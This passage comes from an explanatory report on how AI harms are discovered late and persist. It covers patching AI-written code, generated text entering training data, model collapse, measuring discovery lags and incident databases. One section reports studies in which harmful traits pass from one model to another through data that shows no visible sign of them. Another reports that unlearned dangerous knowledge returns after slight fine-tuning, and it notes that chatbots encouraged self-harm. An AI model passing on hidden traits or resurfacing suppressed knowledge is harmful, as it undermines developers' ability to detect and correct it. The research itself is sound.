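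The team also needs an inventory of the components in each product, with their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a library such as wolfSSL, the inventory shows which products contain that library. But it won't list a function that someone pasted in from another project, and it may miss a renamed fork. It also soon becomes misleading if nobody updates it.

Once the team understands a flaw, it should search for the same pattern elsewhere, starting with the rest of the repository, since agents copy from nearby code. Zhao argues in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that models repeat their mistakes across projects, so a team can scan thousands of repositories for one pattern. Attackers can run the same search, which is a good reason to do it before publishing the flaw.

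The search works best for flaws visible in a single line. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that the security company Theori had AI agents build 28 applications and found few simple injection flaws. Problems that depend on the whole system, such as missing limits on how many requests a user can make, were more common. In one large application, 28% of the flaws let users reach data beyond their permissions, compared with 11% in the small ones. A missing permission check leaves no faulty line to search for. Scans also produce a lot of noise. Theori's scans returned 8,827 detections, of which 434 remained after the company removed duplicates and those it couldn't confirm with a working attack.

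The next step is to write the patch, which can introduce new flaws. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) asked four Claude models to write short programs and then repair them. When the models also received security scan results, their repairs reduced the number of findings by 57% on average. But across the tests, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced at least one new kind of finding. A person should therefore review each patch, and the team should test it and scan the code again. Many maintainers don't have time for this. Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take an average of two weeks to patch.

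*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that a patch also needs an advisory that correctly identifies the affected versions. To write it, the maintainer has to know when the flaw entered the code, and tracing often gets this wrong. If the advisory lists too few versions, some users will wrongly think they are safe. If the maintainer fixes the flaw without an advisory, users may see no reason to update.

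Finally, someone has to confirm that users whose products contain the code have installed the patch. Anthropic counts a vulnerability as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, but warns that this does not guarantee wide installation. A company that runs its program as a web service can update every customer at once and check that it has done so. The maintainer of a free library usually doesn't know who uses it. Download figures show how many people fetched the new version but not how many still run the old one. A device that can't receive updates will keep the flaw until its owner replaces the device.

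## AI-generated content that stays on the web and in training data

Like generated code, text from a language model can spread through copies that the model's developer doesn't control. It can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat the earlier model's mistakes even after its developer has withdrawn it.

### How a nonsense phrase got into language models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless term that sounds like a laboratory technique. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, was mistranslated. The Farsi words for "scanning" and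 "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

The phrase then reached Common Crawl, an open archive of billions of web pages that many developers use as training data. To find out which models had learned it, the researchers gave each model passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-2 and BERT, two early models, didn't produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, as did later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Common Crawl is the most likely source, though OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training data for outsiders to be sure.

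A Russian chemist was the first to warn about the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which he found in a paper and reported in November 2022 on a website where scientists discuss published papers. According to Retraction Watch (2025), Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024, and MDPI changed the wording of a second one. Elsevier defended the phrase in a third paper as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

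People and older software made the original mistake, and it is unclear how much AI contributed. The test shows that GPT-3 had learned the phrase, but not that anyone used a language model to write the later papers, and translation software could have made the same error again. But a false statement that a chatbot invents today could spread the same way. Someone publishes it, others copy or cite it, search engines index it, and a crawler collects it for the next model. Withdrawing GPT-3 would not have removed the phrase from the papers, the archive or the later models.

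### How much of the web is generated

A phrase this strange is easy to search for. Most false statements look ordinary, and nobody has counted how many of those on the web came from a model. Researchers have instead estimated how much text is AI-generated, using detectors that look for typical patterns of wording. A detector flags some human pages by mistake and misses some generated ones. If it catches a share *s* of generated pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human pages, then:

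true share = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Four recent estimates of how much web content is AI-generated differ widely. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, sampled new articles. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled both old and new English pages from Common Crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages in every language and corrected for errors made by AI-text detectors.

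| Study | What it sampled | AI-generated or AI-edited | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, to mid-2025 | About 35% | None on texts over 50 words, in a small test |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI-generated) | Flagged 1.4–1.8% of human articles; missed 0.1–2.0% of generated ones |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
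| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% (English-only pages: 33%) | Main detector flagged 4.5% of human English-only pages; missed about 28% of generated English texts |

The error rates Graphite measured barely change its estimate. But it measured how often AI articles went undetected using articles written entirely by a model, which are probably easier to detect than drafts a person has revised. Its earlier study relied on one detector and gave figures 3.3 percentage points higher on average. That detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Dolezal and colleagues used only 20 generated and 20 human texts at each length, too few to measure a low error rate.

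Detector errors matter more when a sample mixes languages. About a quarter of the pages in Visokay and colleagues' study contained English and another language. Their main detector flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022 as AI-generated, though almost none can have been. Without a correction, these false positives alone would add about seven percentage points to the estimate for the whole web. The same detector caught only 36% of generated texts in other languages, which lowers the estimate.

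Pew found that 10% of English pages were AI-generated, while Visokay and colleagues found 33%, a month apart and with the same main detector. Detector errors don't easily explain the gap. If Pew's detector caught 72% of generated pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, the corrected figure would be about 13%. To reach 33%, the detector would have to have missed more than 70% of generated pages. The two teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. These choices may explain some of the gap. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the total for English is uncertain by a factor of three.

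Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages with generated text was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true because new generated pages keep adding to the total. Most of the growth came from small sites that few other sites link to. In August 2026, generated text was on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6% in the most connected.

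Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their monthly samples and found no significant rise in errors as the share of AI text grew. But they found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were.

### Model collapse

A language model trained on another model's output learns that model's errors and adds its own. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes three sources of error. A finite sample leaves out rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern however much data it has, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. When these errors build up over several generations of models, researchers call the result model collapse.

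In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can get worse when each is trained on the previous one's output. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation was worse at predicting the original articles. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller.

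The loss of rare cases needs no complicated mechanism. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 texts, and *k* of them mention a certain rare disease. A model learns this frequency perfectly and generates 10,000 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is:

(1 − *k* / 10,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is 37%. Once the disease has disappeared, it can't come back, because the next model trains only on the new texts. The table shows the chance that the disease has disappeared after several generations, even when every model copies the frequencies without error.

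| Texts that mention the disease at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 3% |

An average over all topics would barely show the loss. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites similar theoretical findings that collapse removes the rarest cases rather than weakening everything equally.

Critics reply that developers don't throw away the human text. Shumailov and colleagues replaced most or all of the data in each generation, but developers can keep their old datasets and add new pages to them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error in every generation, so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. If the data accumulate instead, generation *n* adds only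 1/*n*² as much error as the first. The total after ten generations is about 1.55 times the first generation's error, and it stays below 1.65 times however many generations follow. In the rare disease example, the original text would always remain in the training set.

Accumulation clearly helps, but researchers still disagree about how much. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which the error levelled off, another that found collapse even when real and generated data were mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

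Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Some researchers use "collapse" to mean that models keep getting worse until they are useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as performing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off at twice that of a model trained on human text has collapsed by the second definition but not by the first.

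A total breakdown looks unlikely as long as developers keep their older human data. A gradual loss of rare knowledge is harder to rule out, because the human share of web pages is falling and standard tests mostly cover common topics. In the experiments, a model usually learns from its own output or that of its direct predecessor, while the web contains text from many models. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a mixture causes the same decline.

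### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model can also inherit a trait from another model's output when the output shows no visible sign of it. As described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student often named the owl as its favourite animal, though neither the instruction nor the word "owl" appeared in the lists. Cloud and colleagues also passed on harmful behaviour this way.

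The proposed explanation depends on the teacher and student models starting with the same weights, the numbers a model adjusts during training. If they do, learning to imitate the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The effect did not appear when the two came from different base models.

Later work shows that a shared starting point matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and how much more likely those students were to name it.

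| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 |

A model can pass on skills as well as preferences to models trained on its output. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in words, a task its base model got right only about 27% of the time. A student model from the same base, trained on the teacher's answers to other questions, reached 59.8% in one version of the experiment. A student from a different base model stayed at 9.5%, no better than before, though it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

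The training method also makes a large difference. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues found that a student trained with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all retrained on the same data. Full retraining also passed on the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed the effect without LoRA in a small model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) therefore goes too far in attributing the whole effect to LoRA. Still, a developer who retrains all of a model's weights on a modest amount of data seems to run little risk.

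Researchers haven't settled what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns this shift from how it changes the numbers. Tang and colleagues found a simpler signal in one family of models. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only how often each number occurred, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in another family.

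A developer that withdraws a model because of a harmful trait should therefore check what it has trained on that model's output. The risk is greatest for the developer's own successor models, which may start from the same base model and train on the old model's output. The developer needs to know which model wrote each piece of training data, because reading the text for harmful content won't be enough. It should also test any successor for the trait alongside a similar model that wasn't trained on the old model's output. The risk looks smaller for other companies' models, since transfer between different base models was usually weak. However, these experiments trained each student on the output of a single teacher, so they provide little evidence about training on a mixture of text from the whole web.

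### Ways to remove generated content

Suppose a company withdraws a health chatbot after learning that it gave the wrong dose for a medicine, and that dozens of websites have copied the answer. The company can ask each site to correct the page or take it down, but it has to find the pages first and can't force most of the owners to act. Deleted pages also survive in archives. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) points out that journalists use the Internet Archive to recover them and check what a site once published. A patient who took the wrong dose may also need an archived copy as evidence, and deleting every copy would destroy that evidence.

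A search engine can delist a page (leave it out of the results) without the site's cooperation. Fewer people will find the wrong dose, but a crawler can still reach the page through links. Graphite reports that articles that are mostly AI-generated largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT, but it found those articles in Common Crawl, where developers get their training data. Common Crawl also keeps old snapshots, so a page that disappears today remains in last year's collection.

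Developers can filter the data before training. The simplest filter keeps only pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it discards everything people have written since. It is also hard to apply, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. It also would not have removed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which was online by 2017.

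A detector can filter newer pages. Suppose 328 of 1,000 pages are generated. At the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for English, a detector would remove about 236 generated pages and 30 human-written ones, and generated pages would still make up about 13% of the remainder. On pages that mix English with another language, the filter could discard more than a quarter of the human text, including some of the rare material that protects against model collapse. A detector also doesn't check whether a page is accurate, such as whether a dose it gives is correct.

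If the company knows the exact false statement, developers can search their data for it. Snoswell and colleagues warn that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove articles that explain the mistake. A filter for the wrong dose would likewise remove pages that explain the error, and it would miss any page that gave the dose in different words.

Watermarks and provenance labels work only if someone adds them when the text is created. To watermark text, a model uses certain words slightly more often, in a pattern that software with the right key can recognise. The pattern weakens when someone rewrites or translates the text, and a short answer may contain too few words to show it. A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a file, that states who or what made the file. It is harder to forge than a watermark, but it is lost when someone copies the text into a new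 page. Both could be more useful for late discovery if they identified the model and its version, because the company could then search for only the withdrawn chatbot's answers.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. It doesn't require anyone to mark text published earlier. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that such rules will be enough, because people can easily get round text watermarks, and suggest verifying which content comes from humans instead. That would help developers collect human text, but would do nothing about the false statements already on the web.

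Once a model has learned a false statement, the developer can try machine unlearning, which aims to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Most methods train the model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted content. This is much cheaper than retraining from scratch, but may only suppress what the model learned. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the dangerous knowledge that a leading unlearning method was meant to have removed. A wrong dose removed this way could also return after a routine update, so the developer should test for it after each one.

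Retraining from scratch without the harmful data is more reliable but costs far more for a large model. It also depends on finding every page that contains the wrong dose, including paraphrases, and on leaving out other text the withdrawn chatbot wrote if the new model is built on the same base model. The company can retrain only its own models, so any other developer that trained on the same pages would have to find the error and retrain too.

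## Measuring the lag between deployment and discovery

The discovery lag is the time from a system's deployment to the discovery of its harm. The longer it is, the more wrong decisions and copied errors there are to repair. Two other lags also start at deployment, one ending at the first warning and the other at shutdown. Comparing the three shows how long each stage took. In the Swedish benefits case, it took five years to discover the harm and another seven to stop the system.

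### Choosing the dates

Jordan's Takaful programme, which uses an algorithm to decide which households receive cash assistance, began in May 2019. Johnson and colleagues date the discovery of harm to October 2021, when the campaign group Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents, which gives a lag of 29 months. The lag is 49 months if measured to June 2023, when Human Rights Watch published its findings. Between those two dates, the agency running the programme revealed that it had stopped using the algorithm to set the size of payments, after complaints that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. The agency had therefore received complaints by October 2022.

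The choice of discovery date can matter even more. Spain's interior ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, which Johnson's team published with their paper, appears to place the first criticism within a year of launch. An outside audit published in 2022, about 15 years after launch, found that the system underestimated the danger to some women.

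Deployment dates can be uncertain too. Epic, which sells records software to hospitals, launched a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The launch year is 2017 in the paper but 2015 in the database.

In the table below, deployment starts when a system enters regular use, and discovery is the first public or official finding of harm. Where the sources disagree, the table uses the paper's date.

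| System | Deployment | First warning | Discovery | Shutdown | Discovery lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO's student grant checks | 2012 | 2023 (press) | March 2024 | June 2023 | 12 years | Algorithm Audit, Dutch cabinet |
| Rite Aid's facial recognition in shops | 2012 | 2020 (press) | December 2023 | 2020 | 11 years | Johnson and colleagues, *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* |
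| Dutch childcare benefits risk model | 2013 | 2014–2016 (staff, about the treatment of parents) | July 2020 | 2020 | 7 years | Dutch Data Protection Authority |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | 2017 | 2021 (city's court of audit) | 2023 | 2021 | 6 years | Lighthouse Reports |
| Swedish benefits risk model | 2013 | None on record | 2018 | 2025 | 5 years | Lighthouse Reports, Computer Weekly |
| Idaho's care budgets | 2011 | Within a year | By 2016 | 2016 | Up to 5 years | *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* |
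| Jordan's Takaful programme | May 2019 | By October 2022 | June 2023 | Still in use in December 2023 | 4 years | Johnson and colleagues |
| Epic's sepsis model | 2017 | None on record | 2021 | Replaced by a new version | 4 years | Johnson and colleagues |
| Arkansas's home care hours | 2016 | Within a year | By 2018 | 2018 | Up to 2 years | *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* |
| Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot | February 2022 | May 2023 | May 2023 | May 2023 | 1 year | Johnson and colleagues |

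The median lag across these ten cases is about five years, but they are not a random sample. DUO's fixed weights have the longest lag and a chatbot has the shortest. The lag probably depends more on whether the people affected can see what a system does than on how complicated it is. DUO, Rotterdam and Rite Aid all stopped using their systems before anyone had formally established the harm, so a warning or press report can be enough to make an operator act.

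### Forty campaigns to end an algorithm

Of the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 ended with an organisation abandoning the algorithm. The researchers divide the process into six phases:

1. Discovery: the public learns that the system exists or that it may do harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics test the system's outputs or request records about its design.
3. Dissemination: they take their evidence to the press, social media or the street.
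4. Dialogue: the owner responds, often by first denying the problem.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair, keep or abandon the system.
6. Death: the owner stops using the system, and the people it harmed seek redress.

The phases can repeat or overlap, and some campaigns skip phases. "Discovery" here includes more than findings of harm. In Pittsburgh, for example, it means the October 2018 publication of a paper that revealed the city's predictive-policing trial, 20 months after the trial began. Students then started filing records requests to find out what the trial had done.

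The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* gives elapsed times only in broad bands, including the time from release to the start of criticism for 30 systems.

| Time from release to first criticism | Systems |
|---|---|
| Under a month | 6 |
| A month to a year | 10 |
| Over a year | 14 |

Almost half of the systems ran for more than a year before public criticism began, and establishing the harm could take much longer. Of 17 systems that organisations deployed and then abandoned, six ended within a month of the first criticism and nine ended more than a year after it. Only two ended between those points.

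Johnson and colleagues report that ending the use of a system took significantly longer, often several years, whenever a court or regulator forced it. In Idaho, the lawyers for people whose care budgets had been cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. The database contains at least one exception, in which a court halted facial recognition on the São Paulo metro within a month of the first criticism.

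These lag times are approximate. The database appears to list Takaful's lag as under a year, but the paper's own timeline puts it at 29 months. Johnson and colleagues also warn that they last updated the information in December 2023.

### Why recent systems seem to be found out quickly

An undiscovered harm has no discovery date, so any average of discovery lags leaves it out. This makes the average much too short for recent systems, because only the harms that are quickest to discover have had time to be found.

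Suppose 1,000 harmful systems went live two years ago. Each has the same chance of discovery every year, and discovery takes four years on average. If *m* is the true average and *t* is how long the systems have been running, then:

share discovered so far = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

average lag among those discovered = *m* − *t* / (e^(*t*/*m*) − 1)

With *m* = 4 and *t* = 2, investigators have discovered only 393 of the 1,000 systems (39%). A researcher who averages the lag over these known cases will report 0.92 years, or eleven months, and miss the other 607 systems. The table shows the result for systems of different ages.

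| Years since deployment | Share discovered | Average lag among those discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 92% | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 71% | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 39% | 0.92 years |
| 1 | 22% | 0.48 years |

The true average lag is four years in every row, but discovery appears eight times faster for the newest systems than for the oldest. Assuming a constant chance of discovery is a simplification. A harm that builds up slowly may be almost impossible to find at first, which would make the early figures even more misleading.

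### Correcting for harms nobody has found

One correction is survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live when some outlive the study. It also counts the time that undiscovered systems have run. In the example, the 393 known systems ran for an average of 0.92 years before discovery, or about 360 years in total, and the other 607 have run for two years each, or 1,214 years in total. Adding these and dividing the sum, about 1,574 years, by the 393 discoveries gives the correct average of four years.

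That calculation assumes a constant chance of discovery. The more general Kaplan–Meier method lets the chance change as systems get older. For each period after deployment, it takes the systems whose harms are still undiscovered at the start and calculates the share whose harms investigators discover during that period. It cannot estimate the chance of discovery beyond the longest period anyone has observed.

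Both versions require knowing how many harmful systems remain undiscovered. A hospital knows which of its patients are still alive, but nobody has a list of AI systems with undiscovered harms. A register of every deployed system would help only partly, because it would include harmless ones. If investigators had found harm in 393 of 1,000 registered systems, the other 607 could be harmful, harmless or a mixture. Survival analysis also usually assumes that systems that leave the study early resemble those that remain. This assumption would be wrong if operators quietly withdrew systems because they suspected a problem.

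The other correction, a reporting-delay model, starts with the known cases. Researchers use older cases to estimate what share of harms surface within a given time, then divide the recent count by that share. If 39% surface within two years, 393 known cases imply about 1,000 in total. The method assumes that new harms surface as quickly as old ones did, and that nearly all the old ones have now surfaced.

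Recent cases are not enough to estimate how long discovery takes on average. The known cases among two-year-old systems would have an average lag of 0.92 years if discovery took four years on average, and 0.97 years if it took ten. Even if the chance of discovery were constant over time, a researcher would need about a thousand known cases to tell these two possibilities apart reliably.

### Bugs in the Linux kernel

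The same problem appears in a much larger set of real data. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and Android phones. These are ordinary software faults, not harms from AI, but their dates are unusually precise. When developers fix a bug, they often add a tag identifying the change that introduced it. Qu measured the time from that change to the fix, which includes the time it took to write the fix as well as the time it took to discover the bug.

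Qu works for Pebblebed, a venture capital fund, and the article also promotes a model she built to catch such bugs early, so she has some interest in showing that bugs stay hidden for a long time. But she describes her method in enough detail for others to repeat the count.

The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, but the median was 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% within a year, while 13.5% lasted at least five years and 4.2% at least ten. The averages were highest for bugs that are hard to trigger. Race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years on average. One memory leak lasted from 2006 to 2025, and reproducing it required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

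Recent bugs seem to have much shorter lives:

| | Introduced in 2010 | Introduced in 2014 | Introduced in 2018 | Introduced in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bugs | 1,033 | 3,991 | 11,334 | 11,090 |
| Average lifetime in years | 9.9 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Share fixed within a year | 0% | 31% | 54% | 69% |

The fall in average lifetime isn't evidence of improvement, because Qu collected the data in January 2026 and no bug from 2022 could have lasted much more than four years. She points this out and prefers to measure the share of bugs fixed within a year, since every bug in the table has had at least that long to be fixed. She thinks the rise in that share from 0% to 69% is real progress, probably due to better automated testing and more people reviewing the code.

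The 0% for 2010 is hard to believe, however, because it would mean that developers fixed none of that year's bugs within twelve months. Probably few of them used the tag at the time, so bugs they fixed quickly would have left no record, and the data would include only those that survived until tagging became common. Even across the whole period, only 28% of the changes that mention a fix have the tag.

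The rise from 54% in 2018 to 69% in 2022 is more credible, but the percentages still leave out bugs that nobody has fixed. In the full data, 13.5% of bugs lasted at least five years and 4.2% lasted at least ten. If 13.5% of the bugs from 2022 are missing, the 69% falls to about 60%. The bugs from 2018 have had longer to be found, so if only 4.2% of them are missing, the 54% falls to about 52%. On this rough calculation, about half of the 15-point improvement is real. The true missing shares are probably larger, because the full data leave out unfixed bugs too.

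Even the overall average depends on how the bugs are selected. It was 2.8 years for bugs fixed in 2025, but Qu considers this figure too high because developers were working through a backlog of old bugs that year. The full history biases the average downward because it starts in 2005, so a bug fixed in 2010 could have a recorded life of at most about five years. The true average may therefore be well above 2.1 years.

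### What incident databases record

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured reporting delays for autonomous-vehicle incidents, which are easy to date. It examined 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports that contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. A curve fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for much of the average.

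This delay runs from an event to its publication, so it is not a discovery lag. People at the scene know at once when a car hits a pedestrian, but a biased risk score has no comparable event. A database that records an incident date and a report date also may not include the date the operator deployed the system.

Abraham and colleagues use a reporting-delay model to adjust the most recent six months of vehicle incidents for reports that have yet to arrive. Before fitting the model, they discard records in which the report is dated more than five years after the incident or before it. These records together typically make up 8% to 13% of the total. The five-year cutoff may be sensible for crashes, where such a long delay could be a data error, but for a biased risk score it would remove the cases that matter, including DUO's and the Dutch tax authority's.

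The database also omits many events. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared these reports with the database's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025 and found almost no relationship, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant, so late reporting does not explain the difference. The researchers conclude that experts who know the industry have to interpret such counts.

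*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that incident databases built from news reports tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harms. Journalists can report a crash on the day it happens, but a small rise in wrongful refusals becomes news only after someone has collected enough cases to show it.

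Definitions can also exclude slow harms. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) quote one repository that defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", and ask whether a harm that one model spreads across many people should count as one incident or many. The choice can greatly change the totals. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. Those entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Most described one person or a safety test, while a few described large numbers of users.

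Mandatory reporting will fill only part of this gap. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so it can speed up reporting without speeding up discovery. Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms and must rely on reports from the people affected. But those people often cannot see the pattern either. The incident reports may not help researchers, because the authorities have no duty to combine or publish them, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

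### How drug safety measures the lag

In drug safety, researchers can often establish all four dates. American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. In 2000, a trial found that patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen had protected the heart. In September 2004, a trial against a placebo showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk, and Merck withdrew it that month. The first warning came about a year after approval, and discovery and withdrawal came more than five years after approval.

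Regulators' lists of approved drugs include those still on the market as well as those withdrawn. Researchers can therefore calculate the share of drugs approved in a given decade that were withdrawn for safety reasons by manufacturers or regulators within ten years of approval, and compare it with the share for another decade. Because every drug is followed for the same ten years, newer drugs do not look better just because less time has passed. The comparison still cannot distinguish a safe drug from one whose harm nobody has found. A higher share could mean either that more drugs were dangerous or that regulators found the danger sooner.

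No comparable list exists for most AI systems. Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations give public notice of an algorithm as early as possible, which would at least establish when each system started. That date may not be enough, though, because an operator can retrain a model every few months and introduce a new harm years after launch, whereas an approved drug keeps the same active ingredient. To measure the lag for that harm, researchers would need the date of the update that caused it.

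## Calculating how much harm a shutdown can still prevent

To estimate how much harm a shutdown prevented, an analyst has to compare the months after it with what would have happened in those months if the system had kept running. The dates of a late-discovered case show only how long the system did damage.

### How harm builds up

Let H be the stock of harm, measured in something countable such as euros of wrongful debt. It changes at this rate:

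dH/dt = a(t) + cH − rH

The running system causes new harm at a rate a(t). Existing harm leads to more harm at a rate c, for example when a wrongful debt accrues interest or other websites copy a false statement. People repair the harm, or it fades, at a rate r.

Suppose a benefits office has built up €10 million of wrongful debts. In one month its system adds €200,000, interest adds 1% (€100,000) and officials cancel 0.5% (€50,000), so the stock grows by €250,000. A shutdown sets a to zero and leaves c and r alone. The debts still grow by about €50,000 in the following month, and from then on:

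stock *t* months after shutdown = stock at shutdown × e^((c − r)*t*)

Five years later the families owe €13.5 million. If officials had cancelled 1% of the debt each month, the total would have stayed at €10 million, and at 3% a month it would have fallen to €3 million. Whenever existing harm grows faster (c) than it is removed (r), the total keeps rising after the shutdown. For a social-media feed, r may be close to zero if users keep following the accounts the algorithm showed them.

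Some AI systems leave behind almost no stock of harm. In *Accumulating Pollutants*, Phaneuf and Requate (2023) contrast noise, which harms people as they hear it, with pollutants that build up. A navigation app that sends lorries down a quiet street is like noise, because switching it off ends nearly all of the nuisance, even if the app has run for ten years.

### Pollution and committed warming

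Economists use almost the same equation for pollutants that accumulate. *Regulation Over Time*, a textbook chapter, sets this period's stock equal to a fraction β of last period's stock plus new emissions. In monthly steps, β is roughly 1 + c − r. If β is 0.9, a tenth of the remaining pollutant disappears each month after the factory closes.

Committed harm also has a parallel in climate science, the Zero Emissions Commitment, which is the temperature change still to come after carbon dioxide emissions stop. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues, 2020) estimated it with several climate models. Grist's *Global heating could stabilize if countries go net zero emissions, scientists say* explains that two effects roughly cancel out. The oceans are still warming up in response to past emissions, while oceans and forests absorb some of the carbon dioxide already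 in the air. Temperatures therefore stay fairly flat, rather than rising for decades as people have often assumed. An analyst of AI harm should likewise subtract repair from delayed harm before saying that things will get worse after a shutdown.

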